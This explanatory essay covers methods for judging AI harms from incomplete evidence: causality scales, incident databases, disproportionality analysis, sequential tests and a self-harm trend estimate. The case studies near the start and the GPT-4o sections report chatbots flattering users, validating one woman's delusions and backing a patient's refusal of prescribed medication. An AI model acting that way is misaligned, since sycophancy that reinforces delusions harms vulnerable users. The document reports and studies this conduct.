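Drug-safety assessors face the same problem whenever a doctor reports that a patient fell ill after taking a medicine. A standard scale from the World Health Organization and its partner centre in Uppsala (WHO-UMC, 2018) sorts such cases by how likely it is that the drug was responsible. The link is "certain" only if the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug could explain the event, and the patient plausibly improves after stopping the drug. The event must also be a specific, recognised medical problem and, where necessary, must come back when the patient takes the drug again (rechallenge). A "probable" link needs reasonable timing, a reasonable response to stopping, and other causes that are unlikely, but it does not require rechallenge. If another cause could equally explain the event, the link is only "possible".

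Stopping and restarting a drug makes the patient their own control. The comparison assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime, which Holland illustrated with the light switch. That assumption is often reasonable for a rash that appears within an hour of each dose.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first clinical reports of psychosis linked to a chatbot, describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had never been psychotic. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection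 tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced during another sleepless night, it told her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother.

The timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed to Ms. A's delusion, and the chat logs show the delusion developing during the conversation. But she also had depression, was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had barely slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking, any of which might have contributed.

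Her recovery is no easier to interpret. Ms. A's delusions cleared within a week in hospital, but in that week her doctors also withheld the stimulant, reduced her antidepressant and gave her antipsychotic drugs. After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. This resembles a positive rechallenge, but she was also taking the stimulant and short of sleep again. She was also using a different model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. If anything, then, the relapse weakens the case against the chatbot.

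The link is "possible" by the drug-safety criteria. Pierre and colleagues go further for the first episode and conclude from the logs that ChatGPT helped her delusions form. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in her care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Both views can be right if the psychosis needed sleepless nights and an encouraging chatbot together, since removing either would then have prevented it.

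Nobody has reported that Brooks had an earlier mental illness, which makes his case look stronger. But Pierre and colleagues warn that sleep loss, drug use or a mild disorder can go unnoticed in press accounts when no clinician has taken a careful history. His stopping ChatGPT also reveals little about its role, because he gave up the belief first and was still using ChatGPT when he asked it to report itself.

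Within a single case, the evidence that a chatbot contributed can be stronger for one harm than for another. A later clinical report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), describes a man in London who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights while talking intensely to ChatGPT. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his mania. But when emergency doctors prescribed an antipsychotic, he refused it and cited the chatbot's advice, which appears in the transcript. ChatGPT's role is therefore better documented for the refusal than for the mania. However, he refused the same drug again weeks later, after his care team had restricted his chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time without ChatGPT's advice.

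Later information can also change the assessment of a case. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who became manic after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can cause mania without any chatbot use.

To learn how common such cases are, researchers have to search whole populations. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* covers the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care and classifies 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis. That is a share of patients, not chatbot users, and it includes only people whose clinicians mentioned AI in the records. Morrin et al. (2026) call for a system in which patients can donate their transcripts and researchers can link them to health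 outcomes. For now, the largest public collections of cases are incident databases, which draw mainly on the news.

### How three databases admit and count incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive to which anyone can submit a report. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents supported by 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The database's editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.

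In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) give editors five questions to ask before they admit an entry:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

To answer the question about cause, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They usually have to judge this from published accounts. The judgement is easy when a car drives itself into a barrier, but psychiatrists with Ms. A's chat logs and medical history could not settle the question in her case. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible, and that the database records allegations without ruling on each one.

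The guide generally excludes forecasts, ordinary outages and errors that never leave a test. In an example from the AI Incident Database, researchers fooled an image-recognition system by slightly altering street signs. This was not an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness, but editors can file such hazards separately as "issues".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates most of this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily process. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most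 articles in a group receive a different label from the group's, the group's label changes to match. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards this process finds each day, about 10 and about 30.

The OECD counts an event as an incident only if AI directly or indirectly causes actual harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

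The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a broader scope. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in a catalogue of AI tools. AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites reports of controversies as well as harms, especially where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. Reviewers check submissions against the repository's criteria.

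| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Submitted reports, which editors check | Automated search of news | Includes public submissions, which reviewers check |
| What counts as an incident | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm |
| Near miss | Incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Hazard | Incident |
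| Classification | Several schemes, none covering every entry | Labels written by a language model, such as type of harm, severity and country | Categories such as location, industry, technology and impact |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the AIAAIC definition and the account of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes. AIAAIC's categories come from a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. Legal definitions are narrower still.

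Suppose a fraudster clones a voice, but a bank employee stops the victim from sending money. The AI Incident Database would record this as a near-harm incident, and AIAAIC's definition would also cover it, but the OECD would probably record it as a hazard. Totals from the three collections therefore aren't directly comparable.

The databases also differ in how they merge reports. The AI Incident Database's editors attach every report about the same event to one entry, including later lawsuits and investigations. They call a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms a "variant". A coordinated campaign can be one incident, with extra entries for parts worth finding separately, so a single entry may cover one forged video or hundreds. The OECD monitor compares each new event with the ten most similar existing summaries and uses a language model to decide whether to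 combine them. It collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD says that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. A lawsuit filed a year after a crash would be added to the existing entry in the AI Incident Database but might count as a new incident in the OECD monitor.

### Near misses and harms that do not make the news

Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, and notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

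The AI Incident Database accepts only some near misses. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, its editors treat the event as a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually don't, because the safeguard worked as designed. This rule keeps out routine events but also evidence of how often only a safeguard prevents an injury. In one set of 100 entries coded for the database, analysts counted 15 near misses and 41 cases of harm, and could not tell which had occurred in the other 44. Near misses far outnumber accidents in fields such as aviation, so the low count probably reflects what journalists cover.

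News coverage also shapes the record of actual harm. As Abraham and colleagues note, the AI Incident Database underrepresents minor events and overrepresents famous ones. Newspapers are likely to report a crash with a photograph, but a job applicant whom screening software wrongly rejects may never learn that AI was involved, and so can't tell a reporter. People also have little reason to publicise a humiliating experience with a chatbot. Brooks wrote to the company responsible more than once to complain, but the public learned of his case through the press.

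Other harms have no single event to report. If chatbots gradually made millions of people slightly lonelier, there would be no date, no identifiable victim and no headline. AIAAIC defines an incident as something sudden, and the AI Incident Database's editors file studies of a general pattern as issues unless they identify particular events. Sidhu and colleagues observe that developers may be unable to detect such diffuse effects either, which leaves the people affected to detect them. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services showing that automated monitoring is incomplete even for technical faults, since people reported 38.3% of incidents.

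The databases also influence the news they collect. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later The Guardian ran an article about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale", and its headline attributed the finding to a study. Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded the database, cite this as a sign of how much the public wants such conclusions and how carefully they need to be drawn.

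### A test against California's collision records

For most kinds of AI, nobody has a complete list of harms to compare with an incident database. Autonomous vehicles in California are an exception. Companies testing them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their total miles driven every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check whether the AI Incident Database showed the same changes over time.

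The database contained 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. From 2019 onwards, the period for which Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources, it never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The database was also a poor guide to changes in California's count. The correlation between the two was only 0.123, which means that one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Delays in news coverage did not explain the mismatch, because shifting the database's figures by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant.

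The researchers also assigned each month to one of six phases, based on how high the month's count was and whether it was rising. The phases, intended as a guide for regulators, run from no evidence of incidents, through rapid expansion, to a harm that is persistent or under control. The phases assigned from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

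Part of that low score was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California's records had at least one collision in every month, so the labels could not match in those months. In the remaining months they matched about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. The relationship is still weak, but the database seems slightly more informative than the kappa suggests.

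News coverage can make recorded incidents rise even as collisions fall. In October 2023 the company Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. California's records show Cruise's collisions falling from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the average level of incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, although the difference was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in media coverage.

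Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They take this to suggest that the growing number of cars on the road explains the incidents, rather than increasing danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.065 to +0.019, so the rate may have dropped sharply or even risen.

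The rate also includes some incidents from outside California among its 39, although all the miles were driven in the state. And because the incidents come from news reports, the rate would fall if journalists reported fewer minor crashes, even if the cars became no safer.

A similar mismatch affects the main comparison. The database's series included Tesla cars under human supervision. It also included at least one entry about allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which was not a collision and would not appear in California's collision records. The two sources therefore disagree partly because they are meant to record different things. The test shows that monthly totals from the database are a poor guide to California's collisions, but the researchers did not match individual events, so they could not tell how many serious crashes the database missed.

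### Whether experts can do better

Abraham and colleagues accept that automated analysis of the database failed, but argue that knowledgeable people can still draw sound conclusions from the reports. To show this, they set aside the Tesla and non-California incidents and read the rest. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, and therefore that changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect changes in miles driven. They identified three turning points from the reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's deployment, shown by a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They say these events revealed two of the most important changes in California's records.

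The comparison partly supports the experts' reading. A statistical method for finding abrupt changes had identified five in California's collision series, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The June 2022 crash came six months after the nearest change, and Cruise's withdrawal two months after. Waymo's first incident predates the period compared. The experts' reading therefore came close to two of the five changes and missed three. It was right about Cruise's withdrawal, which the database's monthly counts had obscured. Knowing that a company has taken its cars off the road keeps a reader from mistaking a surge in articles for more crashes.

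Abraham and colleagues assume that cars are not becoming more dangerous per mile, but whether they are is the question that matters most to a regulator. Under that assumption, every rise in incidents is attributed to more driving, even one caused by a faulty software update. Abraham and colleagues concede that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

Their demonstration was also easy. They made the judgements themselves, without an independent panel, in a paper that had already analysed the California data, although they say they set out to rely on the incident reports alone. A fair test would give the reports to experts who had not seen the official figures, ask them to write down when the risk changed and in which direction, and then score their answers. Autonomous vehicles are also unusually easy to follow, because a few licensed companies operate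 them in known places. Someone reading news reports about chatbots doesn't know who is using which model, or how much.

The paper's study of deepfakes shows how much can depend on the experts' judgement when there are no official records. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents, adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, and found a lasting rise from March 2022. Under their six-phase rules, the period since then counted as persistent but mitigated, but they called it unmitigated, arguing that no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. Yet their analysis found a significant fall after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in August 2020. Nobody keeps a record of deepfakes equivalent to California's records on driverless cars, which could at least show when a judgement was wrong.

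## Estimating rates and trends from incomplete reports

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

A rise in any of these factors raises the count by the same proportion. The annual incident count in Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of statistics, rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* presents this as an acceleration of documented harm and a sign that deployment is moving faster than safety checks. But very different combinations of changes in these factors could have produced the same 2.4-fold increase.

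| What happened | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People used AI more | × 2.4 | unchanged | unchanged | × 2.4 |
| AI became more dangerous | unchanged | × 2.4 | unchanged | × 2.4 |
| People reported more | unchanged | unchanged | × 2.4 | × 2.4 |
| Use grew and AI became safer | × 6 | × 0.4 | unchanged | × 2.4 |
| Use grew and people reported less | × 6 | unchanged | × 0.4 | × 2.4 |

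A sixfold rise in use is plausible. ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Isaak Mengesha and colleagues gathered for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

Underreporting doesn't distort a trend if the share of harms reported stays constant. If a database records 1% of harms every year, its totals are a hundred times too low, but they grow at the right rate. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Small changes at each stage can multiply into a large change in the share recorded, which does distort the trend. If half of the harms that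 reached each stage got through it, 1.6% would enter the database. If 60% got through, 4.7% would, and the count would triple with no change in the number of harms.

It is unclear whether the share of failures that get reported is rising or falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that public attention brings in more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine. It says the loss of interest probably matters far more, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. The share also differs between companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in its records, and that a single research site supplies its largest block of entries. It therefore does not use its counts to estimate how common any failure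 is or which company is riskier.

Analysts who lack figures for exposure and attention can try to correct for both using proxies. In their study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, giving older bookmarks less weight. They measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake". The raw number of incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, while their corrected series rose about a year earlier. However, bookmarks measure interest in the code, not how many fakes people make with it. Shocking incidents also prompt searches, so correcting for searches may remove some of the real harm from the estimate.

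### Disproportionality analysis

Drug-safety analysts often have reports of side effects but no reliable count of the people who took the drug or of the cases that went unreported. They get around this by comparing products within the same collection of reports. In disproportionality analysis, they check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose a regulator collected 2,000 complaints about chatbots:

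| | Self-harm | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Other products | 60 | 1,740 | 1,800 |

Self-harm accounts for 15% of the reports on product A and 3.3% of the reports on other products. Dividing the first by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4.5. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule, which flags a combination of product and harm that has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. Here it is about 54, so product A meets all three conditions.

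The ratio is useful because the number of users cancels out. If product A had twice as many users who behaved the same way, it would get twice as many complaints of every kind, and self-harm would still make up 15% of them. The ratio would also stay the same if product A's users were more inclined to complain about everything.

The ratio does change if people become more inclined to report one particular harm. Suppose newspaper coverage of a lawsuit over a suicide prompted 20 of the 30 self-harm reports on product A. Without those 20, self-harm would account for 10 of 180 reports, or 5.6%. The ratio would be about 1.7 and the chi-square statistic about 1.8, both too low to flag the product. All 20 reports may be true, but the coverage would have increased the share of product A's cases that reached the regulator, while similar cases involving other products stayed unreported. *Exploring the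 complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists news and social media coverage, legal cases, regulatory action and duplicate reports of the same event among the influences on drug reports.

Unrelated complaints can also hide a harm. If a faulty update deleted people's chat histories and led to 400 extra complaints about product A, self-harm would go from 30 of 200 reports to 30 of 600, and the ratio would drop to 1.5.

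Cutroneo and colleagues therefore distinguish a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is a number calculated from the table, from a risk, which is the probability and severity of harm in a population. They treat the calculation as a first screening, after which someone has to check whether the suspected effect is already known and read the individual reports for evidence of cause. Some researchers skip these steps and use the ratios to estimate how common a side effect is or to rank drugs by safety. Critics have named this habit "pharmacovigilance syndrome". Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) warn in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that such misreadings cause unjustified alarm and make true signals harder to find.

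There is some evidence that the ratios track real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 pairs of drugs and side effects, in which higher reporting ratios went with higher relative risks in observational studies. But the researchers had chosen pairs for which European regulators already had enough evidence to act, which made agreement more likely. The method works best for rare, serious events that are often caused by drugs, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. Self-harm is much more common and has many causes, so a high ratio for a chatbot and self-harm would be weaker evidence than the same ratio for a drug and a rare heart rhythm.

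### Aggregated individual reporting

A table like this needs ordinary complaints about named products, including trivial ones. Incident databases contain few of these because they collect mostly newsworthy events and cover every kind of AI system at once. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), a proposal first circulated in 2025, describes a suitable collection. People affected by a specific system report their own experiences with it. The organisation running the scheme combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and decides in advance what it will do if a pattern emerges. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

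The researchers argue that combining reports matters as much as collecting them, and compare two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but the researchers knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had resulted. By contrast, health agencies monitor the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

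Informal aggregation worked for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Likes and reposts on X pushed examples of the model's flattery to the top of people's feeds, which showed that the problem was widespread. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. National publications covered those accounts, but OpenAI did not act on them as it did on the flattery. Dai and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because individual stories are less persuasive evidence of a general fault, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix. Many serious faults cannot be shown as easily as flattery in a funny screenshot.

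What a reporting scheme can achieve depends on who runs it. OpenAI could match reports about ChatGPT to particular updates and reverse a bad one, but it could ignore the results or keep them private. A hospital that buys software to write up consultations can collect its doctors' corrections and press the supplier for changes. An outside charity can publish what it finds, but it has no access to usage records and may run out of money. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation collected reports of regretted YouTube recommendations through a browser extension, and found that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

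Such a scheme would still depend on who chooses to report. Organised groups could flood it with complaints, as they do with online reviews, and many people who had been harmed would not know it existed. Dai and colleagues regard these as problems to study in a working scheme, and their proposal contains no evidence on how serious they would be for a chatbot.

### Testing reports as they arrive

An organisation that collects reports continuously will want to check them continuously, but ordinary statistical tests are not designed for that. If it ran a separate test on each week's reports, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 weeks. Sequential tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the reports are checked.

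Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed such a test to find groups that a system harms more than others. The analyst first lists the groups and finds each group's share of everyone exposed to the system (μ), then chooses how much over-representation would cause concern (β) and the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm (α). If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test checks for evidence that the group sends more than 20% of the reports.

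One version of the test treats the reports as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that each new report will come from the group. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(x − βμ)

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1. In the example, with the largest stake, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can expect to break even. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money will ever reach 1/α dollars to α.

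To monitor several groups at once, the analyst runs a separate bet for each and multiplies the target by the number of groups. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, the analyst raises an alarm when any bet reaches 290 dollars. If half the reports came from the group in the example, reaching that target would typically take about 31 reports. The full procedure also adjusts the stake after each report, based on the reports so far.

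This limit on false alarms applies to a group's share of the reports, so the analyst has to make an assumption about reporting to draw conclusions about harm. A group's over-representation equals its relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) multiplied by its relative reporting rate (its reports per harm divided by the average). If the test finds that a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, and the group sends at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. The analyst cannot confirm the figure of 1.25 from the reports. The basic test also assumes that each report is an independent draw from an unchanging distribution. Dai and colleagues say that this assumption can be relaxed, but an organised campaign by one group could still set off an alarm.

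They tried the method on reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2, to allow for a group that sent false reports at up to twice the average reporting rate. If the betting test had been run as the reports arrived, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. However, the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and had to estimate the number of vaccinated people in each group from separate figures for age and sex.

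A second experiment tested what happens when people report for the wrong reasons. The researchers took about 183,000 mortgage applications rejected by three large American lenders in 2019 and simulated who would complain. The harm was being rejected despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The records contained every rejection, so the researchers could check whether the groups the test flagged had really suffered more of this harm. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the complaints.

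| Who complains | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | Relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | Relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups had been harmed at well above the average rate in every row, even when most complaints came from people whose finances could justify a rejection. Requiring stronger over-representation made the test much slower. A quicker, approximate version did less well. With β at 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with poor finances, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups had a relative risk of only 1.05.

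The test compares groups with one another, so it cannot detect a harm that affects all of them equally. It would probably have missed the sycophantic ChatGPT update. To detect such a harm, an analyst has to compare new reports with old ones.

### An early warning from Reddit

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a neural network to sort the posts into themes, then tracked the themes over time. They found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

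They then simulated what a monitor would have detected at the time. A sequential test, with a 10% limit on false alarms, checked whether the theme of therapy appeared more than 5% above its earlier average. It raised its first alert on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. The timing depended on how well the software had learned the theme. When the researchers used themes learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert.

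An analyst in October 2024 would also have needed to know to watch for posts about therapy. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this might not have seemed important to anyone. Many of the posts about therapy also expressed gratitude, because the writers believed ChatGPT had helped them. The therapy alert was therefore evidence of a change in what people discussed, not of harm, though it could have justified a closer look at how ChatGPT treated distressed users.

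The monitor also measured shares of posts, and posts about basic use and programming became less common as people got used to ChatGPT. If 50 of 1,000 posts concern therapy and 300 of the others disappear, therapy rises from 5% to 7.1% of posts even though the number of therapy posts stays the same. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the rise coincided with GPT-4o's release, but it makes its size hard to interpret.

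The forum's reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 is similarly hard to interpret. In the week after the release, at least 30% of the complaints about the new model involved emotional attachment or support, although only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much these uses matter to people. It could also mean that people emotionally attached to the old model were much more likely to post about losing it, and complaints alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

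### The SORT framework and chatbots' responses to self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate harm and exposure separately, using whatever public sources exist. They first write a precise question with four parts, which they call SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. Their main example concerns conversations between American users and chatbots (subject) in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity). They estimate the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them (risk event), in each calendar year (timeframe).

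They then estimate exposure and harm in two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source. Where none exists, they combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range, and if even the order of magnitude is uncertain they decline to answer. The result falls into one of four categories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
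| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is too flat or too uncertain, they call the question "Unclassifiable".

Incident databases were little help in answering the question about self-harm. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues found one case in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and three for 2025, which they counted as four harms. A language-model search of the AI Incident Database returned two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that each summarised many cases. One of them was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

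The researchers therefore built their estimates from usage figures. They calculated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT. To estimate how many of these conversations went badly, they used OpenAI's tests of successive models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

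| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "Mitigating", with medium confidence, because exposure rose and harm per conversation fell. The label refers to the rate of harm, but by the same estimates, the number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million.

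### Why the result was built into the inputs

The fall from 60% to 33% follows directly from OpenAI's test results, so it isn't a finding about what happened to users. For each month, the researchers multiplied the number of relevant conversations by the undesired share in the tests. Adding up the months and dividing by the total number of conversations gives an average of those shares, weighted by how much people used chatbots each month. The 2024 average had to be 60% because the assumed share was 60% all year, and the 2025 average had to be lower because the assumed share dropped in August.

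The estimated rate would have fallen with any plausible number of users. Multiplying every estimate of use by ten would have multiplied both harm and exposure by ten, leaving the rate unchanged. If use had been constant throughout 2025, the rate would have fallen to 40% instead of 33%. The calculation therefore provides no independent evidence that chatbots became safer in real conversations. It supports that conclusion only to the extent that OpenAI's tests are accurate and apply to everyone.

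There are reasons to doubt that assumption. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the models may have failed less often in ordinary ones. In that case, the estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 is too high, and the later improvement may have been larger or smaller than the tests suggest. The researchers also applied OpenAI's results to other companies' chatbots. If those chatbots accounted for about a third of use in 2025 and did not improve, the average undesired share would have been about 42%. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, could have become worse without affecting the estimate.

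Mengesha and colleagues give "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. To calculate these weights, they simulated many possible values for harm and exposure in each year, judging that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Roughly 82% of the simulated results are "Mitigating" and 14% are "Escalating". The method then moves some weight from both categories to "Unclassifiable" to reflect the disagreement, so the 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer.

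The simulation also drew harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. If they had overestimated the number of users, both figures would have been too high, and the error would have cancelled out in the rate. With the stated margins of error, drawing the figures separately gives an impossible result in about 11% of the draws for 2024, which contain more harmful conversations than total conversations. Linking the figures would have made the fall look more certain, but it would not have tested whether OpenAI's results applied to real users. Outsiders could test that by examining a random sample of real conversations from both years.

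The same framework is more informative for driverless cars, because the harm figures come from a separate source. American regulators received 537 relevant crash reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. If reported crashes had quadrupled, the same calculation would have shown a rising rate. The weight for "Mitigating" is 91%.

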